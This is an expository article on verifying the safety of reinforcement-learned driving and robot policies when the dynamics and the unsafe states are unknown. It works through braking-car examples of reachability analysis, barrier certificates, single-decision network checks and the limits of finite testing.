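# Verifying the Safety of Reinforcement Learning in Self-Driving Cars and Robots When the Dynamics and the Unsafe States Are Unknown

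## What it means to verify a learned driving or robot policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to train software for self-driving cars, walking robots and robot arms. The result is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering, braking or joint movements, and nobody wrote its rules by hand. Verification means trying to establish, before the network controls a real machine, whether it will keep the machine out of danger, or how often it will fail to.

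Classical verification was developed in control engineering and computer science for systems that people had designed and could describe. It starts from a description of how the world responds to each action and a definition of which situations are dangerous. Engineers who train a driving or robot policy by reinforcement learning often have neither.

### States, actions and runs

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions taken one step at a time. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. For a car, this includes its position and speed, the grip of the road, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and people. For a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse, it includes the robot's position, its load, and the positions of other robots and people. An *action* is a command available at that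 moment, such as a steering angle or a wheel speed.

The *policy*, written π, is the trained rule that maps what the machine observes to an action. Sensors capture only part of the state, though textbooks often write the policy as a function of the whole state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that an image can give evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction or contact with other things uncertain.

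The *transition model* gives the next state from the current state and action. It can be certain, with one next state for each action, or probabilistic, in which case T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a car braking on a wet road, it would give the spread of possible speeds and positions a tenth of a second later. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each state and action, perhaps a little for progress and a large negative amount for a collision. A *run* is one episode from beginning to end, such as a trip across town or a delivery to a packing station, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, write the probability of a run as a product:

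P(run) = P(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × T(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) × …

Here s₀ is the starting state. Every later factor combines the policy with the transition model T, so someone who has the policy but not T cannot calculate how likely any run is. They can still operate the machine and observe which runs occur.

### Training without a model

A model-free learner trains a policy without a model of the system's dynamics. The training program lets the current policy act, with some randomness so that it tries different things, and records the rewards. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions that led to more reward more probable, and repeats the cycle many times. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides the methods into policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, and value-based learning, which estimates the total future reward to expect from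 each situation and derives the policy from those estimates. Both need only samples of what happened. Benjamin Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the usual argument for the model-free approach, which is that a policy for one task is often easier to find than a general model of the system's dynamics.

A learned policy is hard to verify because it gives an action for the present moment without predicting what will follow. A value estimate is a forecast, but only of a single number. A low value on the approach to a junction could reflect a likely crash or a long queue, and it doesn't show where the car will be in two seconds. The number also depends on the rewards the designers chose and on a discount that makes distant events count for less, so even a perfect value estimate is generally not a probability of failure.

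Model-based reinforcement learning fits a transition model to observed data and then uses it to find a policy. A verifier can analyze this model, but it may not match the real dynamics. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020), the real dynamics remain unknown, and the fitted network may be inaccurate because the training data cover some situations better than others.

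### Where these policies are in use

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains the software for its driverless taxis by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a separate AI system, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. By August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Reinforcement learning is only one part of that system, so the mileage reflects the performance of the whole vehicle and is weak evidence about a reinforcement-learned policy on its own.

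Research systems rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) turned real driving logs into interactive simulated worlds and trained a policy in them with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. With a search over actions at test time, the policy outscored a replay of the recorded human driving on all three sets of scenarios tested from the nuPlan planning benchmark. Wang then used the policy's runs to train a planner that works from cameras alone. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues use no human driving data. Their simulated cars learn by self-play, in traffic made up of other learning agents.

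Walking was an early success for learned policies in robotics. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) lists several two-legged and four-legged robots that walk and run under such policies. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking controller trained entirely in simulation and moved to real humanoids without further tuning. Boston Dynamics, which trains its Atlas humanoid partly by reinforcement learning, began manufacturing a production version in 2026, with the first units going to Hyundai and Google DeepMind.

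Robotic manipulation is less mature. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a system that roughly halved its failures on hard tasks, such as folding laundry and making espresso, by learning from its own attempts and from human interventions. These were failures to complete the task, so a robot could halve them and still be just as likely to scald someone. The MIT News article *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a network that decides which warehouse robots get right of way. It raised throughput by about 25 percent in simulation but remains far from real deployment.

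### The safety question

A safety verification problem specifies a set of starting states, the policy, the transition model, an *unsafe set* of states that count as a safety failure, and a time horizon. The question is whether any run that begins in the starting set and follows the policy can enter the unsafe set within the time horizon. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the version with no time limit, which requires the state s_t to lie outside the unsafe set for every starting state s₀ and every time t ≥ 0. *Yes-or-no verification* produces either a proof that no run from the starting set can enter the unsafe set or a counterexample.

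*Quantitative verification* concerns how likely failure is. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the task is to check that, from every starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps stays at or below a chosen threshold. For the warehouse robot, the requirement might be at most a one-in-a-million chance of striking a person during a ten-minute delivery. Checking every starting state matters because an average can be misleading. If the robot always hits something when it leaves one rarely used charging bay and never does otherwise, its failure probability averaged over all deliveries may be tiny, even though it is 1 from that bay.

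"Verification" often also refers to a much narrower question: whether a network can choose a wrong action for a given set of inputs. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead and ask whether any lidar reading within a given margin of sensor noise would make the network choose "forward". This check needs no transition model because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, and it has the most mature tools in the field. But someone has to specify in advance which action is wrong for which readings. Safety on the road also depends on the policy and its surroundings together, and Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can pass the check at every step and still crash, because small errors compound over a long run.

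### Training for safety and overriding at runtime

Verification checks whether a finished policy is safe, without changing it. Much of the work on "safe reinforcement learning" instead changes the training to produce a safer policy. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) separates the task of obtaining a sound guarantee for a given policy from that of finding a policy that performs well and satisfies the safety constraint. It puts goals such as arriving quickly in the reward and accidents in the constraint.

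The simpler practice is to include accidents in the reward as a penalty, but this does not establish that the resulting policy is safe. Suppose a collision loses 1,000 points and an aggressive merge gains two by saving time. Training will then favour the merge whenever it adds less than one in 500 to the chance of a collision. That threshold comes from the point values, and nobody chose it as an acceptable risk. More careful methods build safety into each update of the policy, but they tend to need the information about dynamics or unsafe states that is missing here. *SafeAdapt* (2026), for example, begins from a state space already divided into safe and unsafe regions.

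A runtime override works during operation. For example, Waymo's cars carry a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Some overrides don't need an explicit model of the system. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one by reinforcement learning and gives a sufficient condition for it to keep the system safe, but leaves uncertain dynamics and real hardware for future work.

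An override can prevent many accidents, but it does not remove the need to verify. It can have faults of its own, and by changing actions it changes which states the machine visits, so the policy and the override have to be verified together. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats runtime monitors separately for a related reason: they detect trouble during execution and halt the policy so that a person can step in, which is a weaker assurance than a guarantee established beforehand. Halting is usually reasonable for a warehouse robot, but it may create another hazard for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

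### Two things the verifier lacks

The transition model is unknown because the physics is hard to model and human behaviour is even harder. The force a tyre can exert depends on its temperature, its wear, its load and the film of water beneath it, and a car measures few of these directly. Friction and contact are similarly difficult to measure when a gripper closes on a cup. Simulators do not fully solve this problem. *RM-RL* (2025), a paper on precise manipulation, notes that they often fail to capture fine-grained physical properties, while data from real robots are expensive and risky to collect.

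A car's next state in traffic cannot be predicted from laboratory measurements alone, because it depends on other road users, who respond to what the car does. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough because the recorded vehicles do not react to the car under test. A transition model for driving therefore has to include a model of human behaviour, for which there are no accepted equations.

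The unsafe set may also be unknown, because it is hard to write danger down as a set of states, even when everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Prashant and Easwaran observe that such a set may not be available. Often the evidence lies in a camera image, and no one can write a formula for all the arrays of pixels that show a child about to step off a kerb. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a test based on free space would judge it safe, yet the sensible course is to turn round or take another route.

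Some unsafe behaviour is visible only across a sequence of states. Prashant and Easwaran give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, even though each state looks harmless. An engineer can handle this case by adding a running average to the state, but only if someone thought of the rule beforehand. In other cases the standard is a human judgement. Waymo built its Critic to detect undesirable driving, which ranges from breaking traffic laws to braking uncomfortably. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a robot told to wash a cup may complete every motion without getting the cup clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. In a hospital kitchen, a dirty cup would be a safety problem.

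Gaps in the model and in the specification tend to occur together. Manganaris and colleagues remark that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as a system becomes harder to model.

### Unknown, or only unwritten

"Unknown dynamics" covers situations in which a verifier has very different resources. An engineer without usable equations may still have a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Charraut and colleagues report that theirs runs more than ten million agent steps a second on eight graphics processors. Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates camera and lidar data for scenes including rare ones. Its transition rule is encoded in the weights of a large neural network. Even a conventional physics simulator, which is written in code, is usually too complex for a proof tool to analyze in full.

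With such a simulator, an engineer can return to the instant before a near miss, change the other car's speed, and rerun the scenario as often as the budget allows. On a real robot, each attempt takes time and equipment, and a failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue the original plan. But a finite number of safe simulated runs does not establish that every run is safe. The runs also reflect only the simulated dynamics, and no single simulation matches real hardware exactly. To help its walking policy cope with this mismatch, Figure trained it on thousands of simulated robots with different physical parameters.

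The unsafe set may also have no written definition. A program that detects contact, or a person who reviews recordings, can often label a finished run as safe or unsafe without being able to list the unsafe states. Prashant and Easwaran's method uses such a labelling function, which assigns 1 to a safe run and −1 to an unsafe one. An engineer with a simulator and a labeller can count failures, but needs more information to prove that there are none.

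## What a yes-or-no proof must be told in advance

A proof that a policy never fails has to cover runs that nobody has observed, so the verifier needs a way to predict them. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) requires a model of the vehicle, the obstacles around it, and the states those obstacles can be in.

A braking car is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s when a stopped obstacle appears 30 m ahead. The policy commands full braking at once, but the brakes take 0.5 s to act, and the car covers 7.5 m in that time, leaving 22.5 m. A car slowing at a constant a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v, here 112.5/a, so it stops in time exactly when a is at least 5. If the engineers know that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on this road, they can calculate that the car needs 18.75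 m and stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle.

That settles a single starting state. A verifier has to settle a whole set of them.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis moves a set of states forward through time and checks whether it ever meets the unsafe set. For the car, let the unsafe set contain every state with a gap below zero, so that a car stopping with its bumper exactly at the obstacle is just in time. Let the starting set hold every gap from 30 to 31 m combined with every speed from 14 to 15 m/s. The set then moves as follows:

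| Time | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 to 15 | 30 to 31 |
| 0.5 s (brakes act) | 14 to 15 | 22.5 to 24 |
| 1.5 s | 8 to 9 | 10.5 to 13 |
| 2.5 s | 2 to 3 | 4.5 to 8 |
| 3 s | 0 | 3.75 to 7.7 |

The verifier computes each row from the previous one by finding every action the policy could choose in the current set (here always full braking), applying the transition model, and enclosing the results in a new box. The gap only shrinks while the car rolls forward, so its smallest value is the 3.75 m in the last row. No starting state leads to a collision, so the proof succeeds.

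The boxes are slightly too large. The second row includes a car doing 15 m/s with a 24 m gap, but a car at that speed has already covered 7.5 m and has at most 23.5 m left. Extra states like this can make a safe policy fail, but they never make an unsafe one pass, because the box still contains every state the car can reach. The excess tends to grow because each step starts from the previous step's oversized box.

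Real systems also face disturbances, such as wind or uneven brakes. Krasowski writes the set of states reachable at time t as

R(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, w ∈ W }

where ξ is the state at time t of a run that starts at x₀ with control inputs u and disturbances w. The policy fixes u. The transition model is inside ξ, and the engineer must supply both the starting set X₀ and the range W of possible disturbances. If the brakes deliver anything from 6 to 7 m/s², each step has to allow for the whole range.

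*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) adds a precaution for controllers that choose a new action only at fixed intervals. Its verifier encloses both the states at the next decision and those the system passes through on the way, since a robot could clip a corner between two safe positions. The paper counts a controller as certified up to a time horizon if none of these enclosures meets the unsafe set. If the set at one step also fits inside the set at the previous step, no new states can appear later, and the certificate holds for all time.

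No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, because the problem is undecidable. Verifiers compute an enclosure instead, which may include states the system never reaches. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the policy may still be safe, so in practice a yes-or-no method can also answer "unknown". Kresse and colleagues analyzed a simulated car that behaved safely in 1,000 sampled runs and still found a possible violation after three time steps. It could have been a rare failure that the sampling missed, or the boxes in their analysis could have included unsafe states that the car never reaches.

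In 2020 Akshita Gupta and Inseok Hwang tried to apply reachability analysis to a learned controller without knowing the true dynamics. The problem statement in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* takes the unsafe regions as given. Because the answer to whether a controller is safe can only be a "binary yes or no", they also looked for the starting states from which a controller that fails the test is still safe. They did this by working backwards from the unsafe regions to all the states that can lead into them, and removing those states from the starting set.

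Gupta and Hwang replaced the missing equations with a neural network fitted to observed transitions, and added an error margin of three standard deviations estimated on held-out data. They tested nine policies on a simulated ground robot, using models fitted to 300, 600 or 1,000 samples and policies trained for 100, 300 or 600 episodes. The training penalised collisions, yet all nine policies failed because the set of reachable states overlapped one of the two obstacles. A policy for a simulated drone also failed. An error margin can produce false alarms, but all nine ground robot policies failed again when Gupta and Hwang repeated the analysis with the true dynamics. More data and longer training did not consistently enlarge the set of safe starting states, and one policy had no safe starting states.

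These experiments provided a substitute for only one of the missing pieces of information. The obstacles were rectangles and cylinders with known positions, and the state was two coordinates for the robot and three for the drone. Any "safe" verdict would also have depended on the error margin holding everywhere the robot could go, including far from the data.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the reachable set. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, require three things of it. Here f(s, a) is the next state after action a in state s, and λ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1:

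- B(s) ≤ 0 for every s in the starting set
- B(s) > 0 for every s in the unsafe set
- B(f(s, π(s))) − B(s) + λB(s) ≤ 0 for every state s

The last condition is the same as B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s), so if B is zero or negative at one step, it is also zero or negative at the next. A run that begins in the starting set, where B is zero or negative, therefore never reaches an unsafe state, where B is positive.

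For the braking car, a suitable B is the distance the car still needs minus the gap it has. With d for the gap, v for the speed and τ for the time left before the brakes act,

B = vτ + v²/(2 × 6) − d

At the start, B is 7.5 + 18.75 − 30 = −3.75, and every other state in the starting set gives a lower value. In the unsafe set, d is negative, so B is positive. As the car moves, the distance it needs to stop and the remaining gap shrink by the same amount, so B keeps its starting value and stays negative. If the brakes are stronger than 6 m/s², B falls, so the engineer needs to know only the weakest possible braking.

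Zhi and colleagues' definition imposes the last condition at every state, which is stricter than the proof requires. No B can satisfy the definition at the state of a wrecked car that never moves again, because B would have to be positive and also shrink while the state stays the same. The proof uses the condition only where B ≤ 0, and the car's certificate satisfies it there.

The states where a barrier function is negative form what computer scientists call an inductive invariant. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define this as a set of states that includes every starting state, that no transition can leave, and that contains no unsafe state. They assume that before learning starts, the unsafe states have been specified and the engineer can write a formula that gives every next state possible in the worst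 case for each state and action.

Elementary physics gives the barrier for a braking car. For a learned policy with complicated dynamics, Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network on a finite set of states to act as B, and a separate program then checks the conditions over the whole state space. Any state that breaks a condition goes back into the training data, and the process repeats until a candidate passes or time runs out. The check is essential because a barrier fitted to samples may fail between them. It also requires knowledge of the dynamics, since it must prove that no transition crosses the barrier. Manganaris and colleagues count it as an advantage of these methods that they don't require an explicit model, but that applies only to fitting a candidate.

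Zhi and colleagues tried the method on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, adding random noise to the sensor readings. Their version of the last condition must hold for every possible noise value. On each task, the search for a certificate ended in "unknown" at the largest noise level. Simulation at the same levels found between 43 and 1,113 failed runs per task, so these results were not false alarms.

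For such cases they relax the conditions to obtain a probability. B must now be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in the unsafe set, and outside the unsafe set its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability of staying safe forever from a starting state s₀ is then at least 1 − B(s₀), so if B(s₀) = 0.02, it is at least 98 percent. But calculating the expected value requires knowing both the dynamics and the probability distribution of the noise, so this version needs more information than the yes-or-no one.

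### Checking a single decision

The robot with an obstacle directly ahead, which must not choose "forward", poses a smaller problem. Marzari and colleagues specify it with a network N, a region X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. X holds all the lidar readings within the noise margin. The network scores three actions, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Y therefore consists of the outputs with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂). (The survey's own example prints max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe outputs.)

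The survey defines a violation in two ways. In the satisfiability version, the policy violates the requirement exactly when some input x in X produces an output N(x) in the forbidden set Y. A solver searches for such an input and returns it as a counterexample. In the reachability version, the verifier computes the set R(X) of outputs that the network can produce from X, and a violation is defined as R(X) ⊆ Y, which means that every output is forbidden. This definition is wrong because a network that drove into the obstacle on one reading in a thousand would pass, although it would correctly fail the satisfiability version. The correct condition is R(X) ∩ Y ≠ ∅, which means that at least one output is forbidden.

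Most tools compute an enclosure of R(X), which gives the same three answers as before. If the enclosure misses Y, the decision is safe throughout the region. If it lies entirely inside Y, there is a violation. If it straddles the boundary, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the tool computes that forward's score minus the better of the two turns lies between −0.7 and 0.1. A positive value would mean a crash, but the positive part of this range may be only surplus. The tool can then split X in half and recompute. If the halves give −0.7 to −0.2 and −0.5 to −0.05, both are below zero and the proof is complete. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

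The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The most common, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without such units the check reduces to linear programming. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

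*Reluplex* (2017) contains a proof that the problem is NP-complete. An input that breaks the requirement is easy to confirm, by running the network on it once. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list, such as "p or not q or r", comes out true. To see why, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and build a network that computes

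1 − ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

This equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. With 50 clauses, it can output 50 exactly when some choice of values satisfies them all. A checker that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and every other problem in NP. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a version of the problem is NP-hard even for narrow networks, by packing a list of true and false values into the base-4 digits of one input number.

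NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical instances are much easier. The more serious limitation for safety is that the check covers only the network's choice of action, not what happens afterwards. For the braking car, it could prove that the network commands full braking whenever the measured gap is within half a metre of 30 m and the measured speed is close to 15 m/s. The proof would still be valid on a road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², but there the car would need 28.1 m to stop and have only 22.5 m, so it would hit the obstacle.

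### What the engineer has to supply

| Required in advance | Reachability analysis | Barrier certificate | Single-decision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Yes, exact or a sound enclosure | Yes, to show that no transition crosses the barrier | No |
| Bounds on disturbances | Yes | Yes | Only sensor noise, as part of the input region |
| Unsafe set | Yes | Yes | No, but a list of forbidden actions for the region |
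| Starting set | Yes | Yes | No, an input region takes its place |
| Access to the network | Yes, to bound its actions over a set of states | Yes, to check its actions at every state | Yes, to bound its outputs |

Disturbances and starting sets are hard to specify for traffic. The movements of other road users count as disturbances, so the bounds have to include everything they might do. Krasowski often uses very simple models that deliberately overstate what a vehicle can physically do. This keeps the proof valid but can make the car drive too cautiously. Krasowski and colleagues added such a check to a policy for urban intersections, where it blocked unsafe actions as the car drove. The check prevented the car from causing collisions, but the car reached its goal much less often, mainly because it waited until the intersection was certain to be clear. The check did not account for right-of-way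 rules, so it had to allow for drivers who ignored them.

Krasowski considers it infeasible to verify a driving policy in advance for every possible traffic situation. The method in the thesis instead checks actions during operation, when the current situation is known. This shrinks the starting set to roughly one state, but the other requirements remain.

### How far the tools scale

Tools that check a single decision share standard file formats and have an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, held in Lisbon. Marzari and colleagues tested small policies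 trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that lands a simulated spacecraft, and found that tools that bound the outputs handled growing numbers of checks better than exact solvers did. They found no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps.

Analysing the policy and its surroundings together is harder. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the interaction between the network and the dynamics, especially when the dynamics are nonlinear. Tools that analyse the two separately can use fast network checkers but must then combine two kinds of approximation, while tools that analyse them jointly tend to handle the network less efficiently. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between precision and scale, in which precise methods become unworkable as the number of state variables rises. *The FABRIC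 Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the computation needed by combining forward and backward analysis, but the trade-off remains.

Results on small problems can be impressive. Kresse and colleagues repaired and certified five learned cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting a car driving ahead at constant speed. The certificates hold for all time. Verification and repair together took about 19 seconds when the program was given only the unsafe set, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states that make a later collision unavoidable. But the state was only a relative distance and a relative speed, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that propagate sets have succeeded mostly in small simulations of quadrotors and simplified cars, and that many tools cannot yet analyse the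 transformer and diffusion networks that control the newest robots.

Gupta and Hwang's method divides the state space into a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the ground robot needs 10,000 points and the drone a million. Gupta and Hwang noted that their software had handled ten variables and thought this enough for most physical systems. That may be true of a single machine, but a car and five surrounding vehicles have 24 variables if each vehicle has two for position and two for velocity. The same grid would then need 10⁴⁸ points.

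## Why the yes-or-no verdict fails without that knowledge

An engineer who has neither a transition model nor an unsafe set can still run the policy and record what happens. There are five separate arguments that such records cannot support a yes-or-no verdict. Defenders of classical proof can answer most of these arguments, some of them well, but each answer assumes part of the missing knowledge.

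### Finite data and a claim about every run

A yes-or-no verdict of "safe" is a claim about every allowed run, but a test programme can include only finitely many. Suppose a policy fails on average once in 2,000 runs. Each run passes with probability 0.9995, so this unsafe policy would pass all of 1,000 independent runs with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

Running more tests can catch rarer failures, but a policy that fails rarely enough will still probably pass. The same policy has only a 0.7 percent chance of passing 10,000 runs, but a policy that fails once in 20,000 runs has a 61 percent chance. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) state in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of verification from data, that the number of samples needed goes to infinity as the tolerated rate of violations goes to zero.

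The one easy exception is a warehouse robot that can start only from 40 charging bays, always responds in exactly the same way, and works in a building where nothing else moves. Running it once from each bay shows everything that can happen within the time horizon. But the engineer must already know that these conditions hold, because 40 successful runs do not establish them.

### Covering the gaps between samples

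The main reply to this argument is that the dynamics change smoothly, so the system should behave much the same from a state close to a tested one. The usual form of this assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function h is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |h(x) − h(y)| is never more than L times the distance between x and y.

Suppose an engineer tests the braking car from a starting gap of 30 m at eleven starting speeds, from 14.0 to 15.0 m/s in steps of 0.1. Every untested speed in that range is within 0.05 m/s of a tested one. If the engineer knows that changing the starting speed by 1 m/s changes the final gap by at most 3 m, then the final gap in an untested run is within 0.15 m of the gap in a tested one. So if the car stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle in the worst test, eleven tests are enough to prove that it stops at least 3.6 m short from every speed in the range, including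 the infinitely many that weren't tested.

Samari and colleagues give the general version. Write the safety condition as h(x) ≤ 0 for every state x, and choose test points so that every state lies within a distance ρ of one of them. If μ is the largest value of h at the test points, the condition holds everywhere whenever

μ + Lρ ≤ 0

For the car, h is the negative of the final gap, so the sum is −3.75 + 0.15 = −3.6. This guarantee allows no failures and has no probability of error. In the survey, h usually encodes the conditions on a barrier certificate, so each test is a single transition rather than a whole run.

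Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*. They divide the state space into triangles with sampled states at the corners, and fit a barrier function that is linear on each triangle. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the dynamics inside a triangle can differ from their values at its corners. They demonstrate the method on systems with two state variables.

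The method needs a known value of the smoothness constant L, or at least a safe overestimate. For the braking car, L is 0.5 + v/a, which is 3 at 15 m/s if the brakes deliver 6 m/s², and 5.5 if they deliver only 3. So L depends on the braking deceleration, which the engineer does not know. Strong and colleagues point to several ways of estimating L from data, and *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) also allows an estimate in place of prior knowledge. But the steepest slope seen between sampled states can only match or understate the true maximum, because, like a perfect test record, it does not cover the states that were never sampled.

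Some systems have no such constant. A policy that picks the highest-scoring of several actions may brake for one camera image and swerve for an almost identical one, so the two runs can end far apart. Similar jumps can occur when tyres begin to slide or a gripper makes contact.

The number of tests is a further cost. Divide the range of each state variable into ten equal parts, so that the spacing is 0.1 of the range, and test the centre of every cell:

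| State variables | Test points | Greatest distance from a test point, as a fraction of the range | Time at 10 million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.00001 s |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.12 | 0.1 s |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 0.22 | about 317,000 years |

The speed in the last column is roughly what Charraut and colleagues report for their driving simulator. The values in the third column also get worse as variables are added, because the corners of a cell are farther from its centre in higher dimensions. With 20 variables, even 10²⁰ tests leave some states more than a fifth of the range away from any test. Each test also has to begin at a prescribed state, so Samari and colleagues consider the approach suited mainly to simulators. On a real road, testers cannot arrange five other vehicles in every combination of positions and speeds.

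Knowledge of the system's structure can replace most of this data. Samari and colleagues describe a linear system, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the control input, x⁺ is the next state, and A and B are unknown matrices. With n state variables and m inputs, n + m transitions are enough to determine both matrices exactly, provided the measurements are noise-free and the transitions are varied enough. For two state variables and one input, three transitions from a single experiment are enough.

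The braking car has a different useful structure, because a lower starting speed or a larger starting gap never makes a safe run unsafe. One safe run from 15 m/s and 30 m therefore shows that every start at 15 m/s or less with a gap of at least 30 m is also safe, as long as the brakes perform the same way each time. This ordering does not hold in traffic, where braking harder may cause a collision instead of preventing one if a lorry is close behind.

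### One unknown number can decide the verdict

Suppose the engineers know only that the car's deceleration is between 3 and 8 m/s². The car is travelling at 15 m/s, 22.5 m from the obstacle, when the brakes begin to act. At 8 m/s² it stops 8.4 m short of the obstacle. At 3 m/s² it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The verdict changes at 5 m/s². At 5.1 m/s² the car stops 0.44 m short, and at 4.9 m/s² it hits the obstacle at 2.1 m/s. The policy is identical in all four cases, so analysing the network alone cannot distinguish them.

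The correct verdict also depends on what the range means. If the roads vary and the car will meet every value from 3 to 8, some allowed run ends in a collision and the policy is unsafe. If the car will always have one fixed deceleration that nobody has measured, the policy may be safe, and the correct verdict is "unknown".

Planning for the weakest brakes works if the engineers are free to change the policy. A car that approaches at 12 m/s covers 6 m before the brakes act and needs another 24 m to stop at 3 m/s². The total is exactly 30 m, so the car is safe across the whole range. Krasowski uses deliberately overstated vehicle models for the same reason.

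The car then drives 20 percent slower everywhere, including on the dry roads that may make up nearly all of its trips. The proof also holds only if the road never allows less braking deceleration than the assumed lower limit. On ice that allows 2 m/s², the slower car needs 42 m to stop and crashes.

Even with a correct range, a yes-or-no method gives the same "unsafe" verdict whether the bad values are common or rare. If every deceleration between 3 and 8 were equally likely, the car at 15 m/s would crash in 40 percent of these encounters. If values below 5 turned up only once in 1,000 encounters, it would crash in 0.1 percent of them.

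### Unbounded noise and unrestricted drivers

The yes-or-no verdict becomes useless when disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a car starts braking when a sensor reads 30 m, and the true gap is smaller than the reading by a random error. If the reading were exact, the car would stop with 3.75 m to spare, so it crashes if the error is larger than that. Engineers often model sensor error with a normal distribution, in which the error has a positive probability of exceeding any limit. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.75 m, the chance of a crash is about one in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 3.75 m, it is about one in six. The verdict is "unsafe" in both cases because a crash is possible.

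The policy itself can be a source of unlimited variation. Guo, Lee and colleagues object in *RAVE* that existing verification techniques require a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same situation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead train a policy that draws its action at random. If it draws the steering angle from a normal distribution, every angle the car can physically reach is possible at every moment. Engineers can remove this randomness by always using the average action, but then they have to verify a different policy from the one they trained.

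Other drivers raise the same difficulty even in a model without probabilities. If they may do anything their vehicles physically can, an oncoming driver can cross the centre line when the two cars are 15 m apart. At 15 m/s each, they meet in half a second, before the self-driving car's brakes begin to act. Every policy that uses a two-lane road then counts as unsafe, so the verdict can't distinguish careful policies from reckless ones.

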